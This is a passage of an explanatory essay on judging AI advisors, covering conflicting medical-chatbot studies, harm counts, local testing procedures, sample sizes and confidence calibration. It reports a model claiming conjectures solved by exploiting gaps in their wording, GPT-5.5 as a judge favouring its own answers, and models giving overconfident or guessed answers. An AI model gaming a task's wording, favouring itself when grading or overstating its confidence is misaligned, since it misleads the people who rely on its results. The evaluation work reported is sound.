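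The public evidence doesn't settle that allegation. Even if the company's account is accurate, a motive would have had less opportunity to affect the marking, because the doctors didn't know whose answers they were marking. It could have had more influence on the choice of the 100 questions, and OpenEvidence complained that the team had not explained how it chose them. The team published its marking scheme and some sample questions but kept the full set private, and UpToDate objected that nobody else could repeat the test. That is a weakness, though publishing the questions would have let later models train on them.

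OpenEvidence's complaint about leaked exam questions is fair, but the company had itself advertised a perfect score on the licensing exam a year earlier (Kucharski, *Benchmark bickering*). It later promoted its new Darwin model in much the same way. On 8 September, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reported that Darwin had scored 100% on MedQA. The same day, *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026) described a study of OpenEvidence's mistakes about medicines, which included a dangerously high dose. The pharmacists almost certainly tested an earlier version, but a hospital that wants to know whether a tool gets doses right should still test it on doses.

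The study that favoured OpenEvidence also has a conflict of interest. Palmer (2026) reports in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* that the company approached Feng's team three days after the NYU paper came out. OpenEvidence then supplied the questions, helped to plan the data collection, emailed the doctors and paid those who took part. But the researchers have no affiliation with the company, and they fixed their analysis in advance. Feng carried it out without knowing which system was which, and the team published the questions, answers and ratings.

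The company emailed 12,000 doctors, and 149 of them (1.2%) finished the evaluation. A low response rate distorts a blind comparison only if the people who respond have unusual taste in answers. About half of the 149 had OpenEvidence accounts and may have been used to its style. OpenEvidence's win difference on accuracy was 33.8 points among account holders and 22.6 among the rest, so familiarity seems to have helped, but most of the lead remains without it. A more serious concern is that all 620 questions came from OpenEvidence's own users.

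### Why the results differed

Newer general-purpose models can't fully explain the conflicting results, because both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro (NYU used a preview version). It beat OpenEvidence in one and lost to it in the other. OpenEvidence may have improved between February, when the NYU team last queried it, and June.

In both studies, the questions suited the tools that won. General-purpose models won on questions that clinicians had chosen to ask a version of GPT, and OpenEvidence won on questions that doctors had chosen to ask OpenEvidence. People learn what a tool is good for and bring it those questions. Its developers then tune it to the questions they see, which is why Feng and colleagues did not find their own result very surprising. Oermann told Palmer that the NYU questions were short and the OpenEvidence ones far longer. That is hard to reconcile with the 20 examples Feng's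 team printed, each a single sentence, such as one asking what size separates a nodule from a mass in the lung.

Both teams used HealthBench, which helps separate the effect of the questions from that of the grading. The general-purpose models led when AI models marked answers against HealthBench's rubrics, but OpenEvidence led by 14.1 points on accuracy when doctors compared pairs of answers to 187 HealthBench questions. The samples and versions differed, but the grading evidently matters a great deal. OpenEvidence had a larger lead, 24.7 points, on its own users' questions, so the source of the questions probably matters too.

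The graders differed as well. Only Feng's team matched doctors to questions by specialty, and a cardiologist will notice an outdated recommendation for a heart drug that a dermatologist might miss. Within each study, the graders did not agree closely on individual answers. On scales where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the NYU doctors scored 0.10–0.20. Feng's doctors scored 0.23–0.38 on four of the five measures and 0.09 on the fifth, ease of checking. Half of the comparisons in Feng's study took about two minutes or less, which is long enough to notice that an answer looks wrong but hardly long enough to look up its sources. Both studies measured what doctors thought of the answers and did not track what happened to patients.

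Marking answers one at a time tends to produce scores that are close together. At NYU, only 0.45 points separated the best system from the worst. Doctors who see two answers side by side notice smaller differences. Comparing answers this way can make a lead look bigger, but it is hard to see how it could reverse one.

Presentation may explain part of the NYU result. OpenEvidence's worst mark there was 2.84 for clarity, and 13 of the graders' 18 notes about disorganised answers were about OpenEvidence. Feng and colleagues used the company's API because copying answers from its website can garble the formatting or cut them off. The NYU team concluded that OpenEvidence was weak at communication rather than knowledge. That seems too generous, because in their own table of errors, 12 of the 33 notes about missing safety-critical information were about OpenEvidence, more than for any other system.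 Graders didn't have to write notes, so these counts are rough.

Answer length explains much of GPT-5.5's poor results in Feng's study. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. Its win difference on accuracy was −23.2 when its answer was shorter and +2.1 when it was longer. OpenEvidence's was +17.2 even when its answer was shorter. Doctors may have preferred longer answers because they were better, but either way a GPT user could have asked for more detail.

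Leaked questions might have raised the general-purpose models' marks on MedQA and HealthBench. They can't explain the result on the 100 private questions.

So doctors have some reason to prefer OpenEvidence for the kind of question its users ask, but the NYU study is a reason to doubt that they should prefer it for every clinical question. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical research and education centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up simple facts such as drug doses, and takes tricky cases to a general-purpose model for a second opinion. His practice fits the two studies fairly well, although the Wisconsin findings are a reason to check the doses OpenEvidence gives.

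### AI models as graders

Doctors' time is expensive, so many published scores come from AI models marking other models' answers. Feng and colleagues tested this practice by giving GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 the same anonymous pairs the doctors had seen.

The AI judges usually agreed with the doctors about which system was best, but not about the order of the others. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Gemini's rankings averaged 0.47, Claude's 0.27 and GPT-5.5's −0.20. GPT-5.5 scored lowest largely because it favoured its own answers, most of all on accuracy and clinical usefulness. Pooling the three judges' rankings did not help, since the combined ranking scored −0.07. The AI judges also gave more lopsided verdicts than the doctors did.

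With only four systems to rank, tau is unstable, so the exact values deserve little weight. The favouritism is still a good reason to discount the NYU team's HealthBench result, because the three general-purpose models that came out ahead were also the three on its marking panel. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the company that owns UpToDate, made this complaint to Palmer, and although he has a product to defend, Feng's data support him.

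A buyer who sees a score from an AI judge should find out which model gave the score and whether a model from the same company was among those being scored. An AI judge can still save work in a local test if people first mark a sample of the same answers and confirm that the judge agrees with them.

### Counting dangerous answers

An average score can hide the errors that matter most. A tool that gives excellent answers but occasionally recommends a lethal dose may well score higher than one whose answers are all slightly clumsy.

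NOHARM, a test by researchers at Stanford, Harvard and a research network called ARISE, measures harm directly. Lazarus (2026) reports in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI* that it uses 1,100 real clinical cases and about 13,000 judgements by doctors. In the July 2026 results, according to Palmer, four clinical tools made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, while the general-purpose models made them in 8.9% to 24.6%.

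This is the best evidence so far for preferring a specialist tool when a mistake could hurt someone. One weakness is that the researchers had shown the clinical companies their results on an earlier round of 100 questions. Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, objected to the top score of a rival, Doximity, because he said an AI with a perfect memory shouldn't get a re-test. The differences among the clinical tools weren't statistically significant, but if the earlier round helped them, it would also have widened their lead over the general-purpose models.

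The NYU doctors had also flagged harmful content, and found no significant difference between systems. The two results are compatible because, with 100 questions, error rates of 3% and 9% would mean about three harmful answers compared with nine, and chance can easily produce a gap of that size.

Across all the systems in NOHARM, 76.6% of the harmful errors were omissions, in which the AI left out something the patient needed, such as a test or a warning. A grader who only looks for false statements would miss most of these errors.

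### Law and finance

Recent comparisons in law and finance cover much narrower tasks. In *Chinese-Jev*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built small models that read a question in Chinese and choose from a list of answers. They first trained a general model on 10 million examples, then trained separate copies of it on 3 million medical examples, 24,000 law examples and 24,000 finance examples. The extra training raised accuracy from 39% to 60% in law and from 35% to 65% in finance. The law and finance models still scored lower than Jev, a commercial model that covers every field.

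Within about two months Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, had overtaken all three specialists with single models that each cover every field.

| Accuracy (%) | Medicine | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model before specialist training (Wang and colleagues) | 39.8 | 38.8 | 35.4 |
| Three separate specialists (Wang and colleagues) | 87.7 | 60.1 | 64.7 |
| Jev | 84.3 | 68.4 | 78.4 |
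| Smallest single model (Yan and Guo) | 88.9 | 67.8 | 74.0 |
| Largest single model (Yan and Guo) | 91.6 | 82.4 | 84.0 |

The single models had trained on the same medical, legal and financial examples as the specialists, so this result doesn't show that general ability beats specialist knowledge. The largest single model is also about twelve times the specialists' size. Yan and Guo copied the specialists' scores from the earlier paper instead of rerunning those models.

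A comparison within one family of models shows how much the training examples mattered. Qwen3.5-2B, an ordinary general-purpose model, scored 31.5% in law. A model of the same size that Yan and Guo built from the same family and trained on the examples scored 68.7%. What seems to count is whether a model has learned from the field's material, and it matters less whether the model is sold as a specialist. (Whether giving a model documents to consult has the same effect is a separate matter.)

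A lawyer can't use these results to decide whether to believe Claude or the firm's legal research tool, because the questions had fixed answers, as in an exam, and neither team tested Claude, GPT or Gemini. The more useful lesson is that rankings can go out of date quickly, as one from September had by November.

### Testing the advisors on your own past cases

None of these studies asked an AI whether patients would come back to hospital, so they don't validate the model on the manager's question. He can test the model on that question himself, using cases from his own hospital whose outcomes he already knows. A firm could also use the procedure below to test advice on contracts or repairs.

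1. Collect real cases at random. The manager needs patients over 75 who went home after four in the afternoon, either before the ward adopted its rule or from wards that never had one. He should draw them from the full records. If he asks colleagues for good examples he will get the memorable ones, and if he uses questions that staff have already put to an AI he will repeat the home-ground problem of the two medical studies. For each patient he writes down what staff knew at four o'clock, leaving out names and anything they learned later.

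2. Remove anything the model may have seen. That includes published case reports, exam questions and cases that reached the newspapers. It also includes cases that someone has discussed with the model before, if it keeps a memory of past conversations. Recent cases are safest, because they are more likely to postdate the model's training. A second attempt needs fresh cases.

3. Ask in the way that staff would really ask. Kucharski describes a study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, underrated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. The researchers had made it choose an answer after a single message. When OpenAI repeated the test and allowed follow-up questions, the model asked for more information in over 80% of the worrying cases. OpenAI was defending its own product, but a university group then made a similar argument. If staff will be able to converse with the model, the test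 should allow that too, with someone answering its questions from the notes.

4. Give every advisor the same cases. Here that means the general-purpose model, the nurse and any specialist tool the hospital might buy. If the model gets the easy patients and the nurse gets the hard ones, their scores can't be compared. The manager should also include a crude baseline, such as always predicting that the patient will stay at home.

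5. Hide who gave each answer. The hospital's records can settle whether a patient came back, so that part needs no grader. Written advice does. Someone should strip out names and tell-tale formatting, and two people from the right specialty should mark each answer separately. Before they read any answers, they should list what a safe one must contain, because otherwise they will overlook omissions.

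6. Count severe errors and refusals separately from the overall score. The manager has to define "severe" before he sees any results. He might choose any patient whom the advisor would have sent home and who died or came back as an emergency within two days.

A model's accuracy is hard to judge without a baseline. Suppose 5 of 50 patients came back within a month, and the model predicted 45 of the 50 cases correctly. Someone who said "won't come back" every time would also have been right 45 times. The manager would learn much more from how many of the five returning patients the model identified.

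His sample includes only patients whom doctors were willing to send home in the evening, so it provides little evidence about the frailer patients whom the new rule might also release. He can't fill that gap.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the model gets 45 out of 50 right on a set of questions where guessing would do much worse. Its score is 90%, but another 50 cases would probably give a slightly different score. A Wilson interval shows the range of true accuracies that fit the result reasonably well. For a score p on n cases, its two ends are

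(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.9 and n = 50, the middle of the interval is 0.871 and it extends 0.085 either way. The model's true accuracy on such questions is therefore plausibly anywhere from about 79% to 96%. At the bottom of that range it gets one answer in five wrong, and at the top one in 25. More cases narrow the range, but slowly:

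| Right answers | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |
| 450 of 500 | 90% | 87% to 92% |

Fifty cases are enough to show that an advisor is bad. If the model got 25 right, even the upper end of the interval would be about 63%, and the manager could stop testing.

Checking for rare, severe errors takes far more cases. If the model makes no severe errors in 50 cases, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 7% for the true rate. A model that makes a severe error in one case out of 20 has about an 8% chance of making none in 50. With no severe errors in 300 cases, the upper limit falls to about 1.3%. If a small hospital doesn't have 300 suitable cases, it can use a large outside test such as NOHARM to check for severe errors and its own cases to check ordinary accuracy.

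It is also hard to tell from 50 cases which of two advisors is better. Say the model gets 45 right and the nurse 43. They are both right on 40 cases and both wrong on 2, and those cases don't help show which is better. Of the other eight, the model alone is right on 5 and the nurse alone on 3. A fair coin tossed eight times gives a split at least as uneven as 5 to 3 about 73% of the time, so the manager has no real evidence that the model is better. With only eight disagreements, all eight would have to go the same way to meet the usual 5% standard for ruling out chance. If the same pattern continued, it would take about 400 cases to show that the model's four-point lead was real.

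All these calculations assume the cases are independent. Ten questions about one patient provide much less evidence than ten questions about ten patients, because an advisor who misunderstands that patient may get them all wrong. In Yan and Guo's general test, many questions came from the same source records. Accounting for this more than quadrupled the uncertainty, so nearly 97,000 questions provided only as much evidence as about 5,000 unrelated ones. The manager should use one question per patient where he can.

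He should also write down the model's exact version and the date, and repeat the test when the company changes the model. A better average doesn't mean that every answer has improved. Yan and Guo's largest model corrected 14,317 of their middle-sized model's answers, but got 8,640 wrong that the middle-sized one had got right. On one set of questions, about product catalogues, accuracy fell by six points. Keeping some of his cases unused would give the manager a fair test for the next version.

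## Read the AI's stated confidence

The model put 90% on its claim that readmissions would not rise. To use that number, the manager needs to know the model's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. He also needs to know its ranking ability, which is whether it gives higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones, whatever the exact numbers. An advisor can be good at one and bad at the other, and bad calibration is much easier to fix than bad ranking.

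### The measures, worked by hand

Suppose a model answers five questions, each with several possible answers, and states its confidence as a number from 0 to 1.

| Question | Confidence | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Right | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | Wrong | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.8 | Right | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.7 | Wrong | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.7 | Wrong | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |

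The AI's average confidence is 0.8, but it got only two of the five answers right, an accuracy of 0.4. In the formulas below, N is the number of answers, pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The Brier score is the average squared error:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The model's Brier score here is 1.84/5 = 0.368, where 0 is perfect. Someone who ignored the model and said 0.5 every time would score 0.25, and so would do better than someone who took its numbers literally.

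Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with results among answers that have similar confidence. For each group b of n_b answers, it takes the gap between the average confidence P_b and the share of right answers Y_b, and it counts larger groups for more:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |P_b − Y_b|

One of the two answers at 0.9 was right, a gap of 0.4 between confidence and accuracy. The single answer at 0.8 was right, a gap of 0.2, and both answers at 0.7 were wrong, a gap of 0.7. The ECE is therefore (2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.7)/5 = 0.48. The ECE depends somewhat on how the answers are grouped, and would be 0.4 with all five in one group.

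AUROC, which takes its name from a type of graph, measures ranking ability. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(p_right > p_wrong) + ½ P(p_right = p_wrong)

Two right answers and three wrong ones make six pairs. The right answer with 0.9 confidence ties with one wrong answer and ranks above the other two, for a score of 2.5. The right answer with 0.8 confidence ranks below one wrong answer and above the other two, for a score of 2. The AUROC is 4.5/6 = 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

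Subtracting 0.4 from every confidence makes the average match the results and lowers the Brier score to 0.208. The AUROC stays at 0.75 because the order hasn't changed. Anyone with a record of past results can correct an overconfident advisor in much this way. But if the AUROC is 0.5, no correction of this kind will help, because the confidences carry no information about which answers are right.

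### One hundred conjectures

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found a case in which an AI's stated probabilities were badly calibrated but still ranked problems usefully. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. Half were to be obscure and half moderately well known, and the model had to give itself at least a 50% chance of resolving each one. It stated its probabilities on 12 August, then worked on all 100 conjectures until 1 September, using web search, computing tools and several copies of itself in parallel. The solutions came with Lean proofs, though some of these assumed known geometric results that Lean's library lacks.

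The researchers dropped 13 problems. Eight already had solutions when the model gave its probabilities, including two that it had solved while compiling the list. Three had no clear true-or-false form. In two more, the model had exploited a gap in the wording, in one case by setting a parameter to zero so that the equation imposed no condition.

Of the 87 problems left, the model solved 9, or 10.3%. The average chance it gave itself of solving a problem was 61.7%, which would have meant about 54 solutions. The Brier score was 0.351 and the ECE 0.513. But the AUROC was 0.714, so the problems it solved tended to have higher stated chances than those it didn't. The table gives the results by band, with the Wilson interval for each observed rate.

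| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 4.8% | 1% to 16% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 5.3% | 1% to 25% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 17.6% | 6% to 41% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 37.5% | 14% to 69% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 79% |

A mathematician with time for only some of these problems should have started with those where the AI stated the highest confidence. The 26 problems at 0.70 or above contained six of the nine solutions, whereas 26 problems picked at random would contain between two and three on average.

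To estimate the chance of success on one similar problem, the mathematician should replace the stated confidence with the observed success rate for its band. A stated 0.82 then becomes about 38%. That rate comes from only eight problems, and the top band has only one, so it makes sense to merge bands. The model solved 3 of the 61 problems where its stated confidence was below 0.70 (5%, with an interval of 2% to 13%) and 6 of the 26 where it was 0.70 or higher (23%, with an interval of 11% to 42%). A reader could therefore treat any stated confidence of 0.70 or higher as roughly a one in four chance of success, and anything lower as one in twenty.

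Even these intervals are too narrow, because some of the problems were related. One argument solved two of them and another solved three, so the nine solutions amount to about six separate successes.

The model's choice of problems probably explains part of the overconfidence. If its estimates are noisy, the problems it rates above 50% will include many that it happened to rate too highly. A manager who asks a model which of his projects are most likely to succeed will get the same bias. The design also doesn't show how the model performs on problems it rates below 50%. Some of its high estimates came from mistaking a partial result for a proof. The proof for the one problem it rated at 90%, for example, depended on inequalities that it couldn't establish.

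Selection can't explain a similar gap in programming. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) drew 100 programming tasks at random from a standard test. Each model reviewed finished attempts by a copy of itself and estimated the chance that each attempt was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73% when 35% of attempts were correct, Gemini 3 Pro's averaged 77% when 22% were, and Claude Opus 4.5's averaged 61% when 27% were. The models' AUROCs were only 0.51 to 0.58, so the ranking ability that Khaitan and colleagues found in geometry may not hold elsewhere.

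### Harder questions, larger gaps

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, with the analysis plan published in advance. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard material, such as logic puzzles from a law school admission test, but underconfident on easy science trivia and reading comprehension.

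The questions in one set were all of the same type and differed only in difficulty. Given a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, the models guessed the age at which the person would die and stated the chance that the guess was close enough. When the guess had to be within a year, the stated chance averaged 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6% according to official life tables.

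People show the same pattern. One explanation is that confidence follows difficulty only loosely, so when questions get harder, accuracy falls further than confidence does. The models in that study were mostly from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones still show this pattern. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that models predicting their success on command-line tasks lowered their estimates for the harder of two tests, but not by enough. GLM-5.2, the least overconfident of them, overestimated its success by 13 points on the easier test and 15 on the harder one. The manager should therefore discount a 90% on a difficult forecast more heavily than a 90% on a textbook fact.

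Models also differ a great deal from one another. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of them on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some needed spatial reasoning or exact arithmetic, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and others were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. With four options, someone who guesses and always states 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from the same generation, scored 0.367.

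ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. That rests on very little, since its Brier score matches Claude's to three decimal places. The five models that did worse than guessing are better evidence that an advisor can be capable and still state misleading numbers. The test was also designed to expose different kinds of overconfidence, so it can't tell a hospital which model to believe about medicine.

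### Where confidence separates right from wrong

Cross-field comparisons disagree about whether confidence becomes less informative as questions become more specialised.

The most encouraging result for professional users comes from Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, who asked 33 models up to 1,500 questions each from MMLU, a public multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. The average AUROC was highest on applied and professional subjects:

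| Group of subjects | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 |
| Humanities | 0.688 |
| Natural science | 0.662 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 |

The applied subjects' lead over factual recall could be due to chance, but the other four gaps are statistically sound. Easy questions don't explain the applied subjects' lead, because the models were least accurate on those subjects.

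These averages can't be used to pick a model for a field. When Cacioli split the questions in half at random, a model's pattern across subjects in one half barely predicted its pattern in the other (a correlation of about 0.16). Twenty of the models were also tested on whether to keep or withdraw each answer, and their ranking ability on that test was unrelated to their ranking ability on MMLU, so a good result with one way of asking for confidence may not carry over to another.

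*Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) tested five models on general-knowledge questions, MMLU questions, and questions from Indian medical entrance exams (MedMCQA). Accuracy fell as the questions became more specialised, from about 74% to 64% to 45% for GPT-4.1. The models' ability to rank their answers by confidence held roughly steady, with GPT-4.1's best AUROCs at 0.71, 0.62 and 0.67. Ministral-3-3B, a very small model, was right about half as often as GPT-4.1 but ranked its answers better on the last two sets.

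A user can't easily copy this method. The researchers mostly asked the model to judge its own answer and then read the probability it assigned to "yes", which a chat window doesn't display. They also reported the best of nine scoring methods for each model and test, which makes the results look better than if they had chosen one method in advance.

She, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, reached the opposite conclusion. They compared MedQA, the exam questions that the NYU team also used, with MedXpertQA, a set of specialist questions with ten options each. For their main model, Qwen2.5-32B, AUROC fell from 0.781 to 0.506. They then tested five much larger models, which stated their confidence in words or numbers, on 200 questions from each set:

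| Model | Exam accuracy | Exam AUROC | Specialist accuracy | Specialist AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5% | 0.869 | 57.5% | 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0% | 0.842 | 45.0% | 0.538 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0% | 0.815 | 31.0% | 0.532 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0% | 0.542 | 41.0% | 0.408 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0% | 0.461 | 30.5% | 0.493 |

The exam AUROCs are imprecise because a model that gets 95% of 200 questions right makes only ten errors. The specialist figures are based on many right and many wrong answers, and four of the five are close to chance or below it. She and colleagues also tried several ways of correcting Qwen2.5-32B's confidence, and the best result was 0.507.

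These studies conflict less than they seem to, because specialised questions aren't always hard in the same way. An entrance exam tests knowledge that many textbooks repeat, while MedXpertQA requires expert reasoning. If a model has learned only the general medicine, a wrong option may fit what it has learned as well as the right one does. Low accuracy alone can't explain the difference, since GPT-4.1 got 45% on the entrance exams and still ranked its answers fairly well by confidence. She and colleagues didn't test GPT, Claude or Gemini, which may do better on the specialist questions, but users have no good reason to assume so until somebody checks.

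An AI's confidence in a field can also be badly calibrated but still rank its answers acceptably. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) reports severe miscalibration on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions on which Kapikiran and colleagues found that confidence still tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The two studies used different models and methods, but Khaitan and colleagues saw the same combination in geometry.

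### A specialist model can be more overconfident

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a medical model's stated confidence deserves more trust than a general model's. The study compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, with UltraMedical, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra training on medical text. In one task, the models chose the correct definition of a medical term in a patient's notes. In the other, they decided whether a word in the notes was jargon.

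The general model did slightly better on definitions (76.1% to 74.1%, a gap that chance could explain) and clearly better at spotting jargon (58.8% to 53.1%). The medical model was also more overconfident on both tasks, most visibly in its high-confidence answers. On the jargon task, it got 368 items wrong that the general model got right, and in 367 of them it labelled an ordinary term as jargon. The extra training seems to have made it treat almost anything in a clinical note as technical.

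This result comes from one pair of small, old models. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports a similar gap for questions about medical images, with an average ECE of 44% for a medical model and 28% for a general one. But those two models come from different families, so something other than the medical training could explain the gap. Neither result is strong evidence about a commercial tool like OpenEvidence, but both give its buyers a reason to test its confidence separately from its accuracy.

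### Why models guess confidently

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, then a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so a student who wants the best mark should always guess. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that models learn to guess because companies want high scores on these benchmarks.

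Their remedy is to state a threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average gain from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it should say that it doesn't know. At 95% it would gain half a point.

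Asking a model to answer only if it knows doesn't work reliably without such training. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday this way, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They also prove that some errors arise earlier, when a model first learns from text. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model at that stage should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

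The exam argument explains why models answer when they should decline, but it explains inflated percentages less directly. When companies train a model by trial and error on tasks that a computer can mark, the reward usually depends on whether the answer is right, and there is no penalty for a false "99% sure". *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) makes this point, and *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that such training makes models far too confident in their wrong answers. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterward.

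Developers can use a reward that scores the model's stated confidence as well as its answer, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes. Overconfidence therefore depends on how companies train models, and it may shrink. A user can't see how a company trained a given model, so the only way to find out whether it is overconfident is to test it.

### Tone is not a probability

Most AI answers don't include a numerical confidence level, so readers judge confidence from the wording. This is risky because training also shapes the wording. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers during training often prefer fluent, confident ones to hedged ones, so a firm tone may reflect only that preference.

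Models also struggle to put a probability into words even when that is the whole task. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) gives GPT-5.4 a score of 0.96 for describing how likely an event is, but most of the other models it tested were poorly calibrated. No model, including GPT-5.4, scored above 0.40 for describing how uncertain an estimate is. So if a model writes that the evidence "strongly suggests" evening discharge is safe, the manager can't convert that phrase into a percentage. Kahneman and Klein's warning about confident experts applies at least as strongly to a model's confident prose.

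### A procedure for using the number

1. Ask for a probability before the reasons. The claim should be one that events can settle, such as "no more than 8% of patients over 75 who go home after four will return within 30 days". If the number comes first, the manager sees it before he reads a persuasive explanation.

The evidence that early numbers are more accurate is mixed. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, estimates made before the work ranked tasks slightly better than estimates made afterwards for all three models, but the differences could be due to chance. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in question answering, confidence stated after the answer was modestly better, mainly in mathematics. In *CALIBER* (2026), the early number estimates the chance that the model can solve the question at all, and the later one estimates the chance that this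 particular answer is right. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) notes that when a model reasons out of sight before it replies, even a number at the top of the reply may come after most of the work.

The manager can get a second number by asking the model to look for flaws in its answer and then estimate again. Kaddour and colleagues found that this cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one case, a reviewer gave a plausible one-line repair an 85% chance of being correct. The estimate dropped to 25% under instructions to find problems, and the repair did fail. For GPT, though, the request lowered the estimates for both good and bad work, so adjusting them using past results would have worked better.

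2. Repeat the question in other words, in a new conversation so that the model can't copy its first number. One way is to ask for the chance that the claim is false and subtract the reply from 100%. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, did this for 99 trivia answers from each of two models. The answers stayed the same, but rewording the confidence question moved the number by 4 to 8 points on average. It pushed 4% to 9% of answers across a cut-off of 80%. If the manager gets 90% one way and 65% the other, he should treat neither as precise.

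Agreement between a model's repeated answers is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. Meyer and colleagues also had the models answer each question three more times. DeepSeek Flash repeated four of its nine wrong answers in all three new attempts, and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated two of its eight. Repetition can expose an unstable answer, but a model that has learned something false will often repeat it.

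3. Compare the number with past results in the same field. The manager can collect these while he tests the model on old cases, by writing down the confidence attached to each prediction. Say that 30 of 50 predictions came with 90% or more, and 24 of those were right. He should then read "90%" as about 80%, with a plausible range of 63% to 90%. If 12 of the other 20 were right, he should read those as about 60%, but the range is 39% to 78%. The two ranges overlap, so he can't yet be sure that the model's confidence separates its better predictions from its worse ones. Two or three broad bands are as many as 50 cases can support. He should keep the wording of the question fixed, because the rates apply only to numbers he obtains in the same way.

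4. Disregard the number where no such results exist. The answer may still be worth considering, but "90%" should add nothing to it. Nor should the manager save effort by checking only the answers with low confidence. She and colleagues tested a version of that shortcut, in which the model consulted medical documents only when its confidence was low. On the specialist questions, consulting them every time raised accuracy from 14.8% to 26.0%, and no confidence cut-off did better. They recommend looking things up by default in any field where nobody has tested the model's confidence.

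The fourth step applies to the 90% that the manager started with. His old cases can show how often the model is right about whether a single patient will come back, but the 90% was for a prediction about how a rule change would affect the whole ward. Unless the hospital has a record of the model's forecasts for earlier rule changes, he should cross out the number and judge the prediction by the studies, the local facts and the nurse's objections.

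## Recognise confident errors that come from missing grounding

After crossing out the 90%, the manager still has to assess the answer. He can't judge whether it is medically sound, but some errors arise because the model lacked something when it answered, and these often have features a non-specialist can spot.

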